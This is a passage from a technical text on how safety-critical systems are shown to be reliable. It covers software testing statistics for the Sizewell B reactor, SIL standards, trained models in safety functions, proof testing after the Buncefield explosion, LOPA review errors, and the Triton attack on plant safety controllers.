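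Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, explain that the claim for each system was limited by the common-mode failure rates analysts had assigned to it, not by random failures. So better hardware would not have improved either figure.

*Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (The Independent, 1992) reported that some members of the government's advisory committee on nuclear installations feared that such complex software would contain undetected design faults and that the back-up did not cover every fault. The inspectorate asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending the back-up as a "prudent" measure, but the company denied that the back-up was inadequate. The British Computer Society also raised concerns in an open letter. According to Hansard (1993), the inspectorate replied that it was already looking into the safety issues, and Nuclear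 Electric saw no need to change the system.

### The evidence for the software

The inspectorate knew of no method for calculating in advance how often a program would fail. When engineers could not demonstrate the reliability of equipment in the usual way, it had a special procedure that required several separate lines of evidence. The developers had to follow the international standard for nuclear software, trace each feature of the design back to a requirement, and control later changes. Other people then had to verify the work, test the whole system during commissioning and examine the finished product.

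Nuclear Electric's independent assessment took about as much effort as the development. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes one part of the work, static analysis, in which analysts examine a program without running it. Littlewood and colleagues call the whole exercise very expensive for the "rather modest integrity" that the regulator accepted.

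Dynamic tests checked how the running system responded to simulated plant signals. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. Engineers planned to connect the harness to a representative set of the equipment in the second half of 1992. A test took about five minutes on average.

The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the software met the 10^-3 target. This was an expert judgement rather than a measurement, based on the quality of the development process, the analysis of the finished program and the dynamic tests. Other specialists wanted further tests that reproduced real demands in their real proportions, so that statisticians could estimate the failure probability directly. They were seeking more confidence in the 10^-3 figure rather than a lower one. Littlewood and colleagues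 found no objective way to decide whether the extra confidence was necessary, and the inspectorate did not regard any such test method as proven enough to settle the matter.

### How many tests a claim needs

If a program fails on a proportion p of demands, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). For 95% confidence, an unacceptable program should have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. This requires np to be at least the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the number of tests is:

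n ≈ 3/p

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At five minutes a test, the time adds up as follows:

| Failure probability claimed | Tests for 95% confidence | Time | Tests for 99% confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 10 days | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 104 days | 46,000 | 160 days |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 2.9 years | 460,000 | 4.4 years |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 29 years | 4.6 million | 44 years |

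The program has to pass every test. If it fails one, engineers normally correct the fault and start again with new demands, because the earlier passes were for a different program.

Running several harnesses in parallel would shorten the time, and some programs are much quicker to test. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) suggests that many programs in embedded devices are small enough for engineers to run millions of tests easily. A reactor protection system is slower to test because each demand is a plant fault that develops over minutes.

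To support the airliner requirement of 10^-9 failures an hour with 95% confidence, software that runs continuously would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, therefore argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish such rates for life-critical software. Developers also cannot avoid the problem by combining several less reliable programs, since they would then have to prove that the programs fail independently.

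In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Suppose an assessor initially regards all failure rates as equally plausible, then sees a program run for t hours without failure. The probability that it runs for another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). After a year without failure, the program has an even chance of completing another, and the assessor can be 99% sure only that it will get through the next four days or so. Someone who wants to claim much more needs strong evidence from before the test, and the claim then rests mostly on that evidence.

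All these figures hold only if the tests resemble real use. The simulator has to produce each kind of demand as often as the plant would, and someone has to judge every result correctly. Engineers may also be wrong about which conditions are possible. Tests based on Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault that destroyed the Ariane 5, however many were run. Similarly, a simulator built on the same mistaken assumption as the program will not reveal the resulting fault.

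The tests also have to be independent of each other. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens if failures come in clusters, for example because a series of similar inputs all trigger the same fault. Their model has two quantities: the failure probability x and the probability λ that one failure follows another. The chance of passing n tests is then:

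(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1)

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. A program with a failure probability of 10^-3 then has a 1% chance of passing 4,600 tests. If λ is 0.9, its chance rises to 63%, because the failures are as frequent on average but come in runs of about ten, and 4,600 tests can easily fall between two runs. The tester would need ten times as many tests for the same confidence. Resetting the system after each test and choosing the next demand at random makes clustering less likely, which is one reason to specify how engineers run the tests as well as how many.

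Even a small doubt about independence limits how much confidence testing can provide. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who is 70% confident that a simple reactor protection program has no faults. Suppose the assessor also sees a 5% chance that the test results are positively correlated. In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, confidence that the program is fault-free levels off at about 93%, however many tests it passes. The remaining 7% is the probability that the program has faults but the correlated tests all missed them.

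### Claim limits in British practice

British nuclear practice addresses these difficulties with claim limits, which cap the reliability a safety case can claim for a system, whatever the calculated figure. In the 1990s the cap was 10^-5 for redundant systems without diversity, as in the early draft of IEC 61508. Littlewood and colleagues stressed that complex or novel software might justify only a weaker claim.

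The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the inspectorate's successor, keeps this limit in the 2014 edition of its Safety Assessment Principles. In general, a licensee should not claim a common-cause failure probability lower than one in 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the best figure that data and analysis can support for a simple system, and suggests one in 10,000 or one in 1,000 for more complex or novel systems. Computer-based protection systems are rarely simple, so in practice their limits fall in about the range considered for Sizewell B.

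Designers who need more risk reduction than a cap of this kind allows must add a different system. If an analysis requires 10^-6, a fifth redundant channel running the same program adds nothing, but a hard-wired back-up may add a great deal. The cap also stops a company from obtaining a better figure by using a lower beta factor.

More recent reactor designs follow the Sizewell B pattern. For the UK EPR, the design for Hinkley Point C, ONR asked for justification of the reliability figures for the computerised systems and a non-computerised safety system, separately and in combination. It also wanted agreement on the scope of independent checks, including statistical testing. For a later design, the company seeking approval itself identified significant shortfalls in how developers had produced the main computer platform, and planned work to address them. ONR accepted that a hardware-based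 secondary system provided adequate diversity.

Statistical testing has become a normal part of the evidence since the dispute over Sizewell B. The University of Bristol developed its own version of the method and, in a submission to REF 2021, a British assessment of university research, described it as giving a "scientifically defensible reliability estimate". A research report published by ONR concludes more cautiously that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

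The evidence also has to remain valid when the program changes. At the Darlington nuclear station in Canada, the design of the protection software made it infeasible to show that a change would not harm reliability, so the operator could not get changes approved once the system was in service. Replacing a valve's spring leaves the valve much the same, but a small correction to a program can alter its behaviour on inputs that seem unrelated to the correction.

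### Development methods instead of a measured rate

Most industries don't test software on the scale of the table above, even for SIL 2 or 3. IEC 61508 instead lists development techniques and rates each one, from highly recommended to not recommended, at each SIL. The weakness of this approach, as Carrone points out, is that it may be impossible to prove a program reached the SIL if nobody can derive its failure rate with confidence.

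Felix Redmill, a British safety consultant, and John McDermid of the University of York are among the best-known critics of this use of SILs. They objected that there is little evidence that the methods prescribed for a level achieve the failure rates in its band. A team may follow every recommendation for SIL 3 and still produce a program that fails once in 100 demands. The standard's factor of ten between levels comes from risk calculations, and nobody has shown that the additional methods at each level make programs ten times as reliable.

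Field data give the critics some support. Littlewood and colleagues reproduce failure records for industrial software in which most systems fell short of SIL 2 and many fell short of SIL 1. Some hadn't improved much after years of use, partly because their owners kept adding functions. The comparison is rough, because many of the failures had no bearing on safety and users probably left others unreported. The records also cover ready-made software from various sources, so they don't directly test the standard's recommendations. But if ordinary good practice yields roughly SIL 1, SIL 3 requires a hundredfold improvement from methods whose effect is largely unmeasured.

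Defenders of the standards reply that more rigour still makes sense where a failure would do more harm. Littlewood and colleagues accept this argument, but they criticise the standards of the time as technically too weak to be a basis for certification. Each added requirement tends to remove or reveal some class of fault, so it is reasonable to set more requirements for a reactor than for a warehouse. Defenders can also point to software that has run for many years in hundreds of aircraft without failing.

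These replies justify the order of the levels better than they justify the rates attached to them. The aircraft record became available only after the aircraft had flown, and a new program differs from those that produced the record. Some standards avoid the problem by keeping the levels and dropping the rates. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) quotes a warning in the aviation software standard DO-178C that the likelihood of a software error cannot be quantified in the same way as that of a random hardware failure.

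Dropping the rates leaves an analyst without a number for the multiplication rule. One compromise is to treat the development method as evidence and combine it with testing. In an example from Salako and Zhao, an assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is no more than 10^-3, partly because the developers had to meet SIL 3, and then updates that belief with test results. The 90% is still a judgement, but other people can see and dispute it.

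### Trained models inside a safety function

IEC 61508 was written for programs whose behaviour a designer specifies in advance. Its software part lists artificial intelligence for correcting faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, take this entry to mean only a control system that uses AI to reconfigure itself after a fault, which would make it unpredictable. A model that recognises a person on a railway track is part of the safety function from the start, and the entry doesn't clearly cover it.

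ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, deals with the question more directly. It sorts AI technology by whether engineers can assess it under existing functional safety standards, need additional methods, or know of no adequate method. It also distinguishes models that take part in a safety function from models that engineers use only to develop one. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The technical specification meant to follow it, ISO/IEC TS 22440, includes a part on requirements.

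Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, think an AI component can be given a SIL target. The target depends on what happens if the function fails, so the hazard analysis can treat the component as a black box. They propose showing that the component meets the target by assigning it part of the budget for dangerous random failures.

Suppose a camera and a trained model detect gas leaks for a shutdown function with a target PFDavg of 0.005. If the camera, the logic and the valve account for 0.003 of that, the model may miss at most 0.002 of leaks. By the 3/p formula, it would have to detect all of 1,500 representative leaks to show this with 95% confidence. If the target were ten times stricter and divided in the same proportions, the number would be 15,000. A model that processes an image in a fraction of a second could work through either set in a day,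 so most of the effort would go into collecting realistic images of leaks.

Calling the model's errors random is questionable, however. A model with fixed parameters and no random element makes the same mistake every time it receives the same image, so the failure is systematic. As with other software, one can still give the failure a probability, but only for a particular mix of images. Moving to a foggier site can raise that probability even if the model is unchanged. A second copy of the model would add no protection, and even a separately trained one might fail on the same images.

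Braband and Schäbe recognise the need for representative data. They illustrate the problem with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" from a single measurement. If each group follows a normal distribution, the dividing line must lie at least 3.1 standard deviations from a group's mean to keep that group's error rate below 10^-3. The error rate depends entirely on the tails of the distributions, where training data are scarcest. If the real tails are slightly heavier than assumed, the error rate can be many times higher. Real models use thousands of measurements, and no one knows their true distributions.

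The error rates that Lohn compared with the SIL bands in 2020 are now mainly of historical interest. The best image classifiers of the time failed on more than one image in 100, which put them in SIL 1 at best if each image counted as a demand. A system that processed ten images a second would have needed an accuracy of 99.999997% to keep errors to one in 1,000 hours, which is still too many for any SIL. Lohn's other finding does not depend on the models' accuracy. Their performance declined gradually as images became less like the training data, so there was no sharp boundary within which an operator could rely on them.

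Lohn also considers licensing AI systems the way authorities license pilots or reactor operators, through examinations, supervised experience and continued monitoring. Human operators differ from each other, which gives some protection against the whole workforce making the same mistake. Copies of one model lack this protection, although one thorough set of tests can cover them all.

Service experience could in principle replace the analysis of a model. For SIL 4, Braband and Schäbe require 3 × 10^8 failure-free hours, which is 3/p for a failure rate p of 10^-8 an hour. A fleet of 10,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would accumulate those hours in six years. The model would have to stay the same throughout, and retraining it would restart the count from zero.

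## Buncefield and the testing of safeguards that sit idle

A safety function can pass every check before it enters service and still be out of action when it is needed years later. This happened on 11 December 2005 at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, where petrol overflowed from a storage tank and exploded. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* is the official account of the underlying causes. The authority, then made up of HSE and the Environment Agency, regulates sites where major accidents could happen.

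### The overfilled tank

Tank 912 held up to 6 million litres and had two protections against overfilling. An automatic gauge measured the level, displayed it in the control room and triggered three alarms as the tank filled. If the petrol rose past all three alarm levels, a separate high-level switch was meant to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. The site's operator was Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd, a joint venture between Total and Chevron, but Total's employees ran it day to day.

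Petrol began flowing into the tank at 18:50 on Saturday. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, so its reading stayed the same while the level kept rising. The three alarms all used that reading, so none of them sounded. The supervisors relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full, and noticed nothing. The high-level switch did not respond either, and at 05:37 petrol started to spill from vents in the roof.

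In the still air, the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public saw it and alerted the staff. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people and engulfed over 20 tanks. Nobody died, but the toll could have been much worse on a working day, when the neighbouring industrial estate was busy.

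The supervisors had two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow, but little chance of spotting the problem. Their one screen could show only one tank fully at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. Another site controlled the pipeline, and the supervisors didn't know that the flow through it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. The screen had an emergency stop button, but several supervisors didn't know that it had never been connected.

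The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, when the tank returned to service after maintenance. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes they called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. No one established why it kept sticking. If all 14 count as dangerous failures, the gauge failed about 0.006 times an hour, nearly 600 times the lowest rate that IEC 61511 lets a company claim for an ordinary control system.

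### The lever and the padlock

Motherwell had fitted a new high-level switch, made by TAV Engineering, on 1 July 2004. If the tank became too full, its floating lid would lift a weight hanging from the switch and start the shutdown. Technicians could test the alarm circuit without filling the tank by raising a lever on the switch. Afterwards they were supposed to return the lever to the horizontal and padlock it there.

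The lever could also drop below the horizontal. TAV designed the switch so that it could detect low levels as well, and technicians tested it for that use by lowering the lever. On Tank 912, where the switch had to detect a high level, lowering the lever disabled it. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they installed the switch without it. After tests, the lever was left down or free to fall. TAV had not explained what the padlock was for, and nobody at the depot knew. After the explosion, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

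The test therefore made the failure possible, and the next test would probably not have revealed it. A technician who found the lever down and raised it would have set off the alarm as expected and recorded a pass. Only a record of the lever's position before the test would have shown that the switch had been disabled since the previous one. In *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, Green and Bell (2017) recommend recording results both "as found" and "as left".

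### One organisation behind both layers

The gauge and the switch were separate devices, and the switch could act without an operator. But Motherwell maintained the gauge and supplied and installed the switch, and the same managers were responsible for noticing when either was unreliable. An engineer looking only for shared sensors or wiring might have counted the two devices as independent layers.

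Supervisors didn't use the electronic defect log consistently, and the 14 gauge failures were missing from it. The Operations Manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but kept using the tank for the three months until the new switch arrived. Tank 911 operated without a switch for at least nine months. The COMAH Competent Authority points out that each layer's weakness increased reliance on the other, and that management never examined the two layers together.

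The depot handled four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in seven days, and shift handovers were short and unpaid. The operating company's board met twice a year and never scrutinised the site's safety report, which a contractor had written. Total assessed its contractors' use of personal protection but not their technical ability. Auditors checked whether procedures existed but did not check whether anyone followed them.

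HSE and the Environment Agency secured convictions against five companies. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, the fines and costs came to almost £10 million. The judge blamed slackness and complacency more than cost cutting.

Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures also describes how poor management affects protection layers, with badly run sites in place of difficult inputs. Suppose management at one depot in 20 is so poor that each layer fails on half of all demands, while at the other 19 each layer fails once in 100. Averaged over all depots, a layer fails on about 3.5% of demands, so multiplying the averages for two layers predicts that both fail about once in 840 demands. They fail together about once in 79, more than ten times as often, and almost all of these failures happen at the badly run depot. Industry-wide averages would not show this even if the layers at each depot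 shared no equipment and failed independently.

### The arithmetic of proof tests

The approximation λτ/2, used earlier for valves with a hidden failure rate of λ per hour and a test every τ hours, comes from averaging over the time between two tests. The device works just after a test. By t hours later it has failed with a probability of 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. A demand can arrive at any time, so the average over the interval is:

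PFDavg ≈ (1/τ) × ∫ λt dt from 0 to τ = λτ/2

For a device with a failure rate of 10^-6 per hour and a yearly test, this gives:

10^-6 × 8,760/2 = 0.0044

This is in the SIL 2 band. The derivation assumes that the test finds every hidden failure, that the crew repairs it immediately, and that the device works when the crew leaves.

Real tests often miss some failures. Green and Bell give examples of crews who don't test under normal operating conditions, don't look for blockages in the thin pipes that lead to a sensor, or don't check that a valve closes fully. Some components can't be tested completely. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* mentions canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, which a test would destroy. Proof test coverage is the share of hidden dangerous failures that a test reveals.

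Let the coverage be c, and suppose the remaining failures stay hidden until an overhaul every T hours. The two groups of failures then contribute separately:

PFDavg ≈ cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT/2

If the yearly test finds 80% of failures and the overhaul comes every ten years, the result is:

0.8 × 0.0044 + 0.2 × 0.044 = 0.012

The device has dropped to SIL 1. The test misses a fifth of failures, and these now account for about 70% of the device's probability of failure on demand because they stay hidden ten times as long as the failures it catches.

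Tests can also cause failures. If one test in 100 leaves the device disabled until the next test, the device is unavailable for an additional 1% of the time, which adds 0.01 to its PFDavg.

| Assumptions | PFDavg | RRF | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect yearly test | 0.0044 | 228 | 2 |
| Test finds 80% of failures, overhaul every ten years | 0.012 | 82 | 1 |
| As above, and 1 test in 100 leaves the device disabled | 0.022 | 45 | 1 |

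Even monthly testing would lower the last figure only from 0.022 to 0.019. It would not affect the failures that remain until the overhaul, and it would not reduce the contribution from testing mistakes, because there would be twelve times as many, each lasting a twelfth as long.

A second person who checked the device after each yearly test and caught nine in ten of these mistakes would lower the figure to 0.013. This is a better result for much less work, but only if the second person knows what to look for. At Buncefield, a colleague who also thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering would have approved the switch as it was. The investigators found that the switch was frequently inoperable. If half of the tests left it inoperable, its PFDavg was at least 0.5, however reliable its parts were.

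### Partial stroke testing

Fully closing a shutdown valve stops production, so a plant that runs continuously may be able to test the valve fully only once every few years. In between, operators can use partial stroke testing, which moves the valve part of the way and back while the plant keeps running. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would close completely or seal tightly.

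HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses illustrative figures for a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year. Of these, 0.009 are failures that a partial stroke would reveal, such as a stuck valve, and 0.007 are failures that only a full test would find. If the plant shuts down for a full test every four years and does no other tests, the PFDavg is:

0.016 × 4/2 = 0.032

With a partial stroke test every three months as well, it becomes:

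0.009 × 0.25/2 + 0.007 × 4/2 = 0.015

The quarterly tests more than halve the failure probability. But even hourly tests could not reduce it below 0.014, because the failures they miss could still go undetected for up to four years, until the next full test. To reach SIL 2, the operator would have to test more of the valve's functions or run the full test more often. A full test every two years would reduce the probability to 0.008.

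HSE adds the condition that demands must be much rarer than the least frequent test, which in this example takes place once every four years. Otherwise, a real demand may well be the first thing to reveal a failure that the quarterly partial tests can't find.

### Requirements while the plant is running

After Buncefield, industry, trade unions and regulators formed the Process Safety Leadership Group to improve standards at fuel depots. The group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) summarises what IEC 61511 requires once a safety system is in service. The company must test the whole system, from sensor to valve, according to written procedures and at the interval assumed in the design calculation. It must also use competent people for this work and document who is responsible for each task.

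To compare actual demands and failures with the design assumptions, the company has to record every demand on the system, how the system responded, and every failure, including those found in tests. If someone had recorded the failures of a gauge that stuck about once a week, the comparison would have shown within a month that it was failing more often than the design assumed.

Companies sometimes have to bypass safety functions, for instance during maintenance. The Process Safety Leadership Group advises against any bypass while a tank is filling. If one is unavoidable, the company should assess the risk first, have an authorised person sign for it, set a time limit and tell the next shift. An alarm or similar signal should show that the bypass is active. The lowered lever on Tank 912 was in effect a bypass with none of these controls.

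Even short bypasses can use up much of the permitted failure probability. The device with a PFDavg of 0.0044 stays in SIL 2 only if bypasses total no more than about 49 hours a year, assuming demands are as likely during a bypass as at other times. The nine months that Tank 911 spent without a switch would add 0.075 to the average over ten years, which is most of the failure probability that SIL 1 allows.

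Any change to the system, including its software or settings, requires a review of how the change affects safety. Before the system enters service, a team with at least one competent member from outside the design project must assess whether it achieves the required SIL. The team repeats the assessment after a modification or if the system fails to perform its function. Periodic audits check whether people follow the procedures.

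Hertfordshire Oil Storage's safety report called for a review whenever the company replaced critical equipment, but no one considered doing one for the new switch in 2004. Reviewers would normally have checked whether the switch needed a different test procedure, and in doing so they might have learned what the padlock was for.

### Changing the test interval

The first test interval comes from the design calculation, and the company should adjust it as operating data accumulate. For a target of 0.005 and an assumed λ of 10^-6 per hour, the basic formula allows 10,000 hours between tests, or a little under 14 months.

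In an example from Green and Bell, 750 devices operated in the same conditions for ten years, a total of 6.57 × 10^7 hours, and had 14 dangerous failures. That is a rate of 2.1 × 10^-7 per hour. If all 14 were hidden until a test, the formula would allow more than five years between tests. A cautious engineer would use a higher rate, because 14 failures could be a lucky result. The upper 95% confidence limit is 3.3 × 10^-7 per hour, which still allows more than three years. These intervals assume perfect tests and would be shorter if the tests missed some failures.

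A single depot rarely has that much data. Suppose it has 20 switches and has found no failures in five years. The 3/p rule used to set the number of software tests then gives 95% confidence only that λ is below 3.4 × 10^-6 per hour. This bound is too high to confirm the original assumption of 10^-6, so it can't justify a longer test interval.

It takes less data to show that a failure rate is worse than assumed than to show that it is better. If the same 20 switches had failed four times in five years, the estimated rate would be 4.6 × 10^-6, and the interval would have to shrink to three months. If the original assumption were right, four or more failures would occur by chance in only about one in 80 five-year periods. Green and Bell say that companies generally change their assumed failure rates only if experience is worse than expected. This is sensible, since lengthening an interval by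 mistake leaves failures hidden for longer, while shortening one by mistake mostly costs money.

Both calculations depend on complete records. An analyst who relied on Buncefield's electronic defect log would have counted none of the 14 times the gauge stuck.

### Risk assessments for tank overfill

Fuel companies had to work out how reliable their overfill protection should be, and many used LOPA. HSE asked its laboratory to examine 15 of their assessments. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009, HSE research report RR716) presents figures from all 15 and discusses seven in detail. The review relied on the companies' descriptions without checking them against the sites.

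In 11 of the 15, the existing protection consisted of two alarms that both depended on an operator's response. The other four had an automatic trip as the second layer, as Buncefield did. No company claimed that its overfill protection complied with IEC 61511.

The estimates of how often something would start an overfill ranged from about 12 times a year to once in 4,000 years. Some of this difference is real, because some sites receive more deliveries than others. But several companies had divided an event into steps and multiplied their probabilities as if the steps were independent, which can produce very low frequencies.

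Chambers and colleagues also found many mistakes in how companies credited safeguards. Many assessments did not show that the layers were independent, and the same level sensor or controller often appeared in more than one layer. Several assigned a failure probability below 0.1 to alarms or trips that did not meet the standard. Companies commonly took the figure of 0.1 for both the gauge and the operator from the standard's example tables, without showing that it applied to their site.

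One company storing jet fuel had counted gauge failure as a cause of overfilling, then claimed a risk reduction factor of 10 for the control system, its alarms and the operator. By its figures, the remaining gap was a factor of less than five, too small to require a SIL. Without that credit, the gap would be about 46, which falls in the SIL 1 range. The company later decided to install a SIL 2 function.

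Another company reduced its estimated accident frequency by a factor of five for staff training and a further factor of two for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Chambers and colleagues rejected both. The company also claimed a factor of about three for gauge alarms, although gauge failure was already on its list of causes. Without these three credits, the estimated frequency would be 33 times as high. But the company had probably overestimated how often the gauge failed, and the reviewers considered its choice of a SIL 2 function reasonable.

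Errors that offset each other like this are hard to detect without varying the assumptions to see how much the result changes. Only one of the 15 companies had done so, and only for a single variable.

The Process Safety Leadership Group's guidance, published later in 2009, requires overfill protection of at least SIL 1 (an RRF above 10) for large petrol tanks that fill at more than 100 cubic metres an hour. A site may need a higher level, depending on its own risk assessment. The protection should preferably be automatic, and physically and electrically separate from the gauge. The group considers protection that depends on an operator unlikely to exceed SIL 1.

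SIL 1 may seem a modest requirement after such a large explosion. According to the guidance, a separate level sensor, a simple controller and a valve that closes on failure should be enough to meet it. Tank 912 already had a separate switch designed to close the valves automatically, so its protection was not very different in design. Much of the improvement therefore has to come from testing and maintenance.

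Regulators asked for new assessments based on this guidance. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A discussion of some common pitfalls*, report that many of the same problems remained. Some companies claimed credit for a gauge alarm when the gauge's own failure had started the event. Others treated two alarms as separate layers although the response to both depended on the same valve. Some assumed that an operator would make a mistake once in 1,000 times, a rate that HSE's specialists considered very low without strong evidence. One engineer could not say where his company's error probabilities came from, but said the company had always used them.

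## The Triton attack and failures caused on purpose

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia deliberately tampered with the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down in an emergency, whereas the high-level switch at Buncefield was disabled unintentionally. Security researchers named the malware Triton, after Triconex, the Schneider Electric product line it targeted. *Hackers Successfully Shut Down Some 'Critical Infrastructure'* (2017), a Reuters story published by Fortune, describes the attack as the first reported breach of an industrial plant's safety system by hackers.

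### Two unexplained shutdowns

E&E News, an American energy news service, identifies the plant as Petro Rabigh, a large refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea. In June 2017 a Triconex controller shut down part of it for no apparent reason. Schneider's specialists tested the unit on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline, and the control room screens again showed nothing wrong. This time investigators searched more widely and found the malware. It had infected at least six controllers, and the plant stayed down for more than a week.

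The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the August shutdown to bugs in the malware. Several controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant went into its safe state. Designers include such checks so that a broken controller stops the plant instead of leaving it unprotected. The checks worked only because the intruders had made a mistake. With better code, the intruders might have kept control of the safety system until they wanted to use it.

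In *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against an employee of a research institute linked to the Russian defence ministry. Prosecutors allege that the malware would have disabled the safety system while everything appeared normal, so that the intruders could damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Early accounts differed about the motive. Everyone interviewed for a New York Times report, relayed in SecurityWeek's *Hackers Tried to Cause Saudi Petrochemical Plant Blast*, thought an explosion was the most likely aim. But a Schneider director quoted in Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* considered the motive unclear.

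### When an attacker creates the demand

A disabled safety system doesn't cause an accident by itself. The American government's analysis of Triton, quoted in a 2017 alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, found that a process running correctly would keep running, but that the damage could be severe if someone attacked the process at the same time. According to E&E News, investigators concluded that the intruders had also breached Petro Rabigh's control system. The intruders may therefore have been able to cause an emergency and block the response to it.

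The illustrative pressure vessel shows what this does to the arithmetic. After a control fault, the alarm fails 1 time in 10, the relief valve 1 time in 100 and the shutdown function 1 time in 200. The probability that the vessel bursts is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 5 × 10^-6

Now suppose an intruder silences the alarm, disables the shutdown function and then raises the pressure. Two of the three failure probabilities become 1:

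1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

This attack is 2,000 times as likely to burst the vessel as an ordinary control fault. The company tolerates one burst in a million years, so even if such attacks were the only cause of bursts, it could tolerate only one attack in 10,000 years.

| What the intruder disables before raising the pressure | Probability of a burst | Highest tolerable attack frequency |
|---|---|---|
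| Nothing | 0.000005 | Once in 5 years |
| Shutdown function | 0.001 | Once in 1,000 years |
| Shutdown function and alarm | 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Every safeguard | 1 | Once in a million years |

The figure in the third row stays at 0.01 because the relief valve relies on a spring, which nobody can reprogram over a network. If the company had replaced the valve with a second programmable function on the same network, the ordinary calculation might give an equally good result, but an intruder could directly cause the situation in the last row.

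If intruders disable the shutdown function for two months in ten years, its average failure probability rises from 0.005 to 0.022. That average is correct for demands that occur by chance, most of which would fall outside the two months. Unlike a worn valve, however, an intruder can also raise the pressure during those two months, when the function is certain to fail.

A similar problem arises in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failure, where ordinary use brings a mix of easy and hard inputs. An attacker looks for the hardest one. A program that has passed thousands of representative tests may still fail every time for an attacker who has found one bad input. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because they reproduce the plant's usual mix of demands.

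Redundancy within the controller offers little protection either. The intruders reprogrammed a Tricon TMR (triple modular redundancy) controller, in which three channels vote on each decision. If one channel fails, the other two outvote it. But if an intruder loads the same altered program into all three, they agree on the wrong answer, which amounts to a beta factor of 1.

A proof test may miss the change as well. Rob Lee, head of the security company Dragos, told Dow Jones that owners who discover an intrusion may not know whether anyone has altered the safety system's code unless they take the system apart. An attacker who changes how a safety system responds in an emergency can leave its response to a test unchanged, so the test's coverage of this kind of failure could be close to zero. The specialists who examined the controller in June missed the malware even though they had reason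 to suspect a fault.

Unlike faulty equipment, attackers also learn from the defence. According to the FBI, the intruders went back into a file server after the August shutdown to find out how the plant had responded. E&E News reports that they had also prepared for the stronger login checks the plant introduced.

Even a safety function that works as designed can help an attacker, because a state that is safe for the process can leave the site insecure. *Risk Assessments Considering Safety, Security, and Their Interdependencies* (2022) gives the example of emergency doors that open when someone triggers a safety function, letting an intruder into the building.

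### What the safety standards require

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, published a year before the attack, required a security risk assessment of the safety system. The company must cover every device connected to that system, describe the threats and their possible consequences, estimate how likely they are, and determine what further risk reduction is needed. A second clause requires the design to provide "the necessary resilience" against the risks identified.

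Cusimano and Gale (2018) explain in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* that safety assessments traditionally covered random and systematic failures but not sabotage or hacking. A company could therefore have a SIL 3 system with an excellent test record without knowing who could change its program.

Neither clause quantifies resilience or explains how to combine the likelihood of an attack with the calculation that sets the SIL. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires even less. Engineers must consider malicious action when they identify hazards if it is reasonably foreseeable, and in that case the standard recommends a security analysis.

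The book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* judges both standards insufficient against weaknesses that investigators had already found at nuclear plants. Some plants had left factory passwords unchanged, and some operators charged their phones from USB ports in the control room. IEC 61511 requires access control for sensitive functions but gives no guidance on who should have access. Even if guards work in pairs, one can do things at a keyboard that the other can't see.

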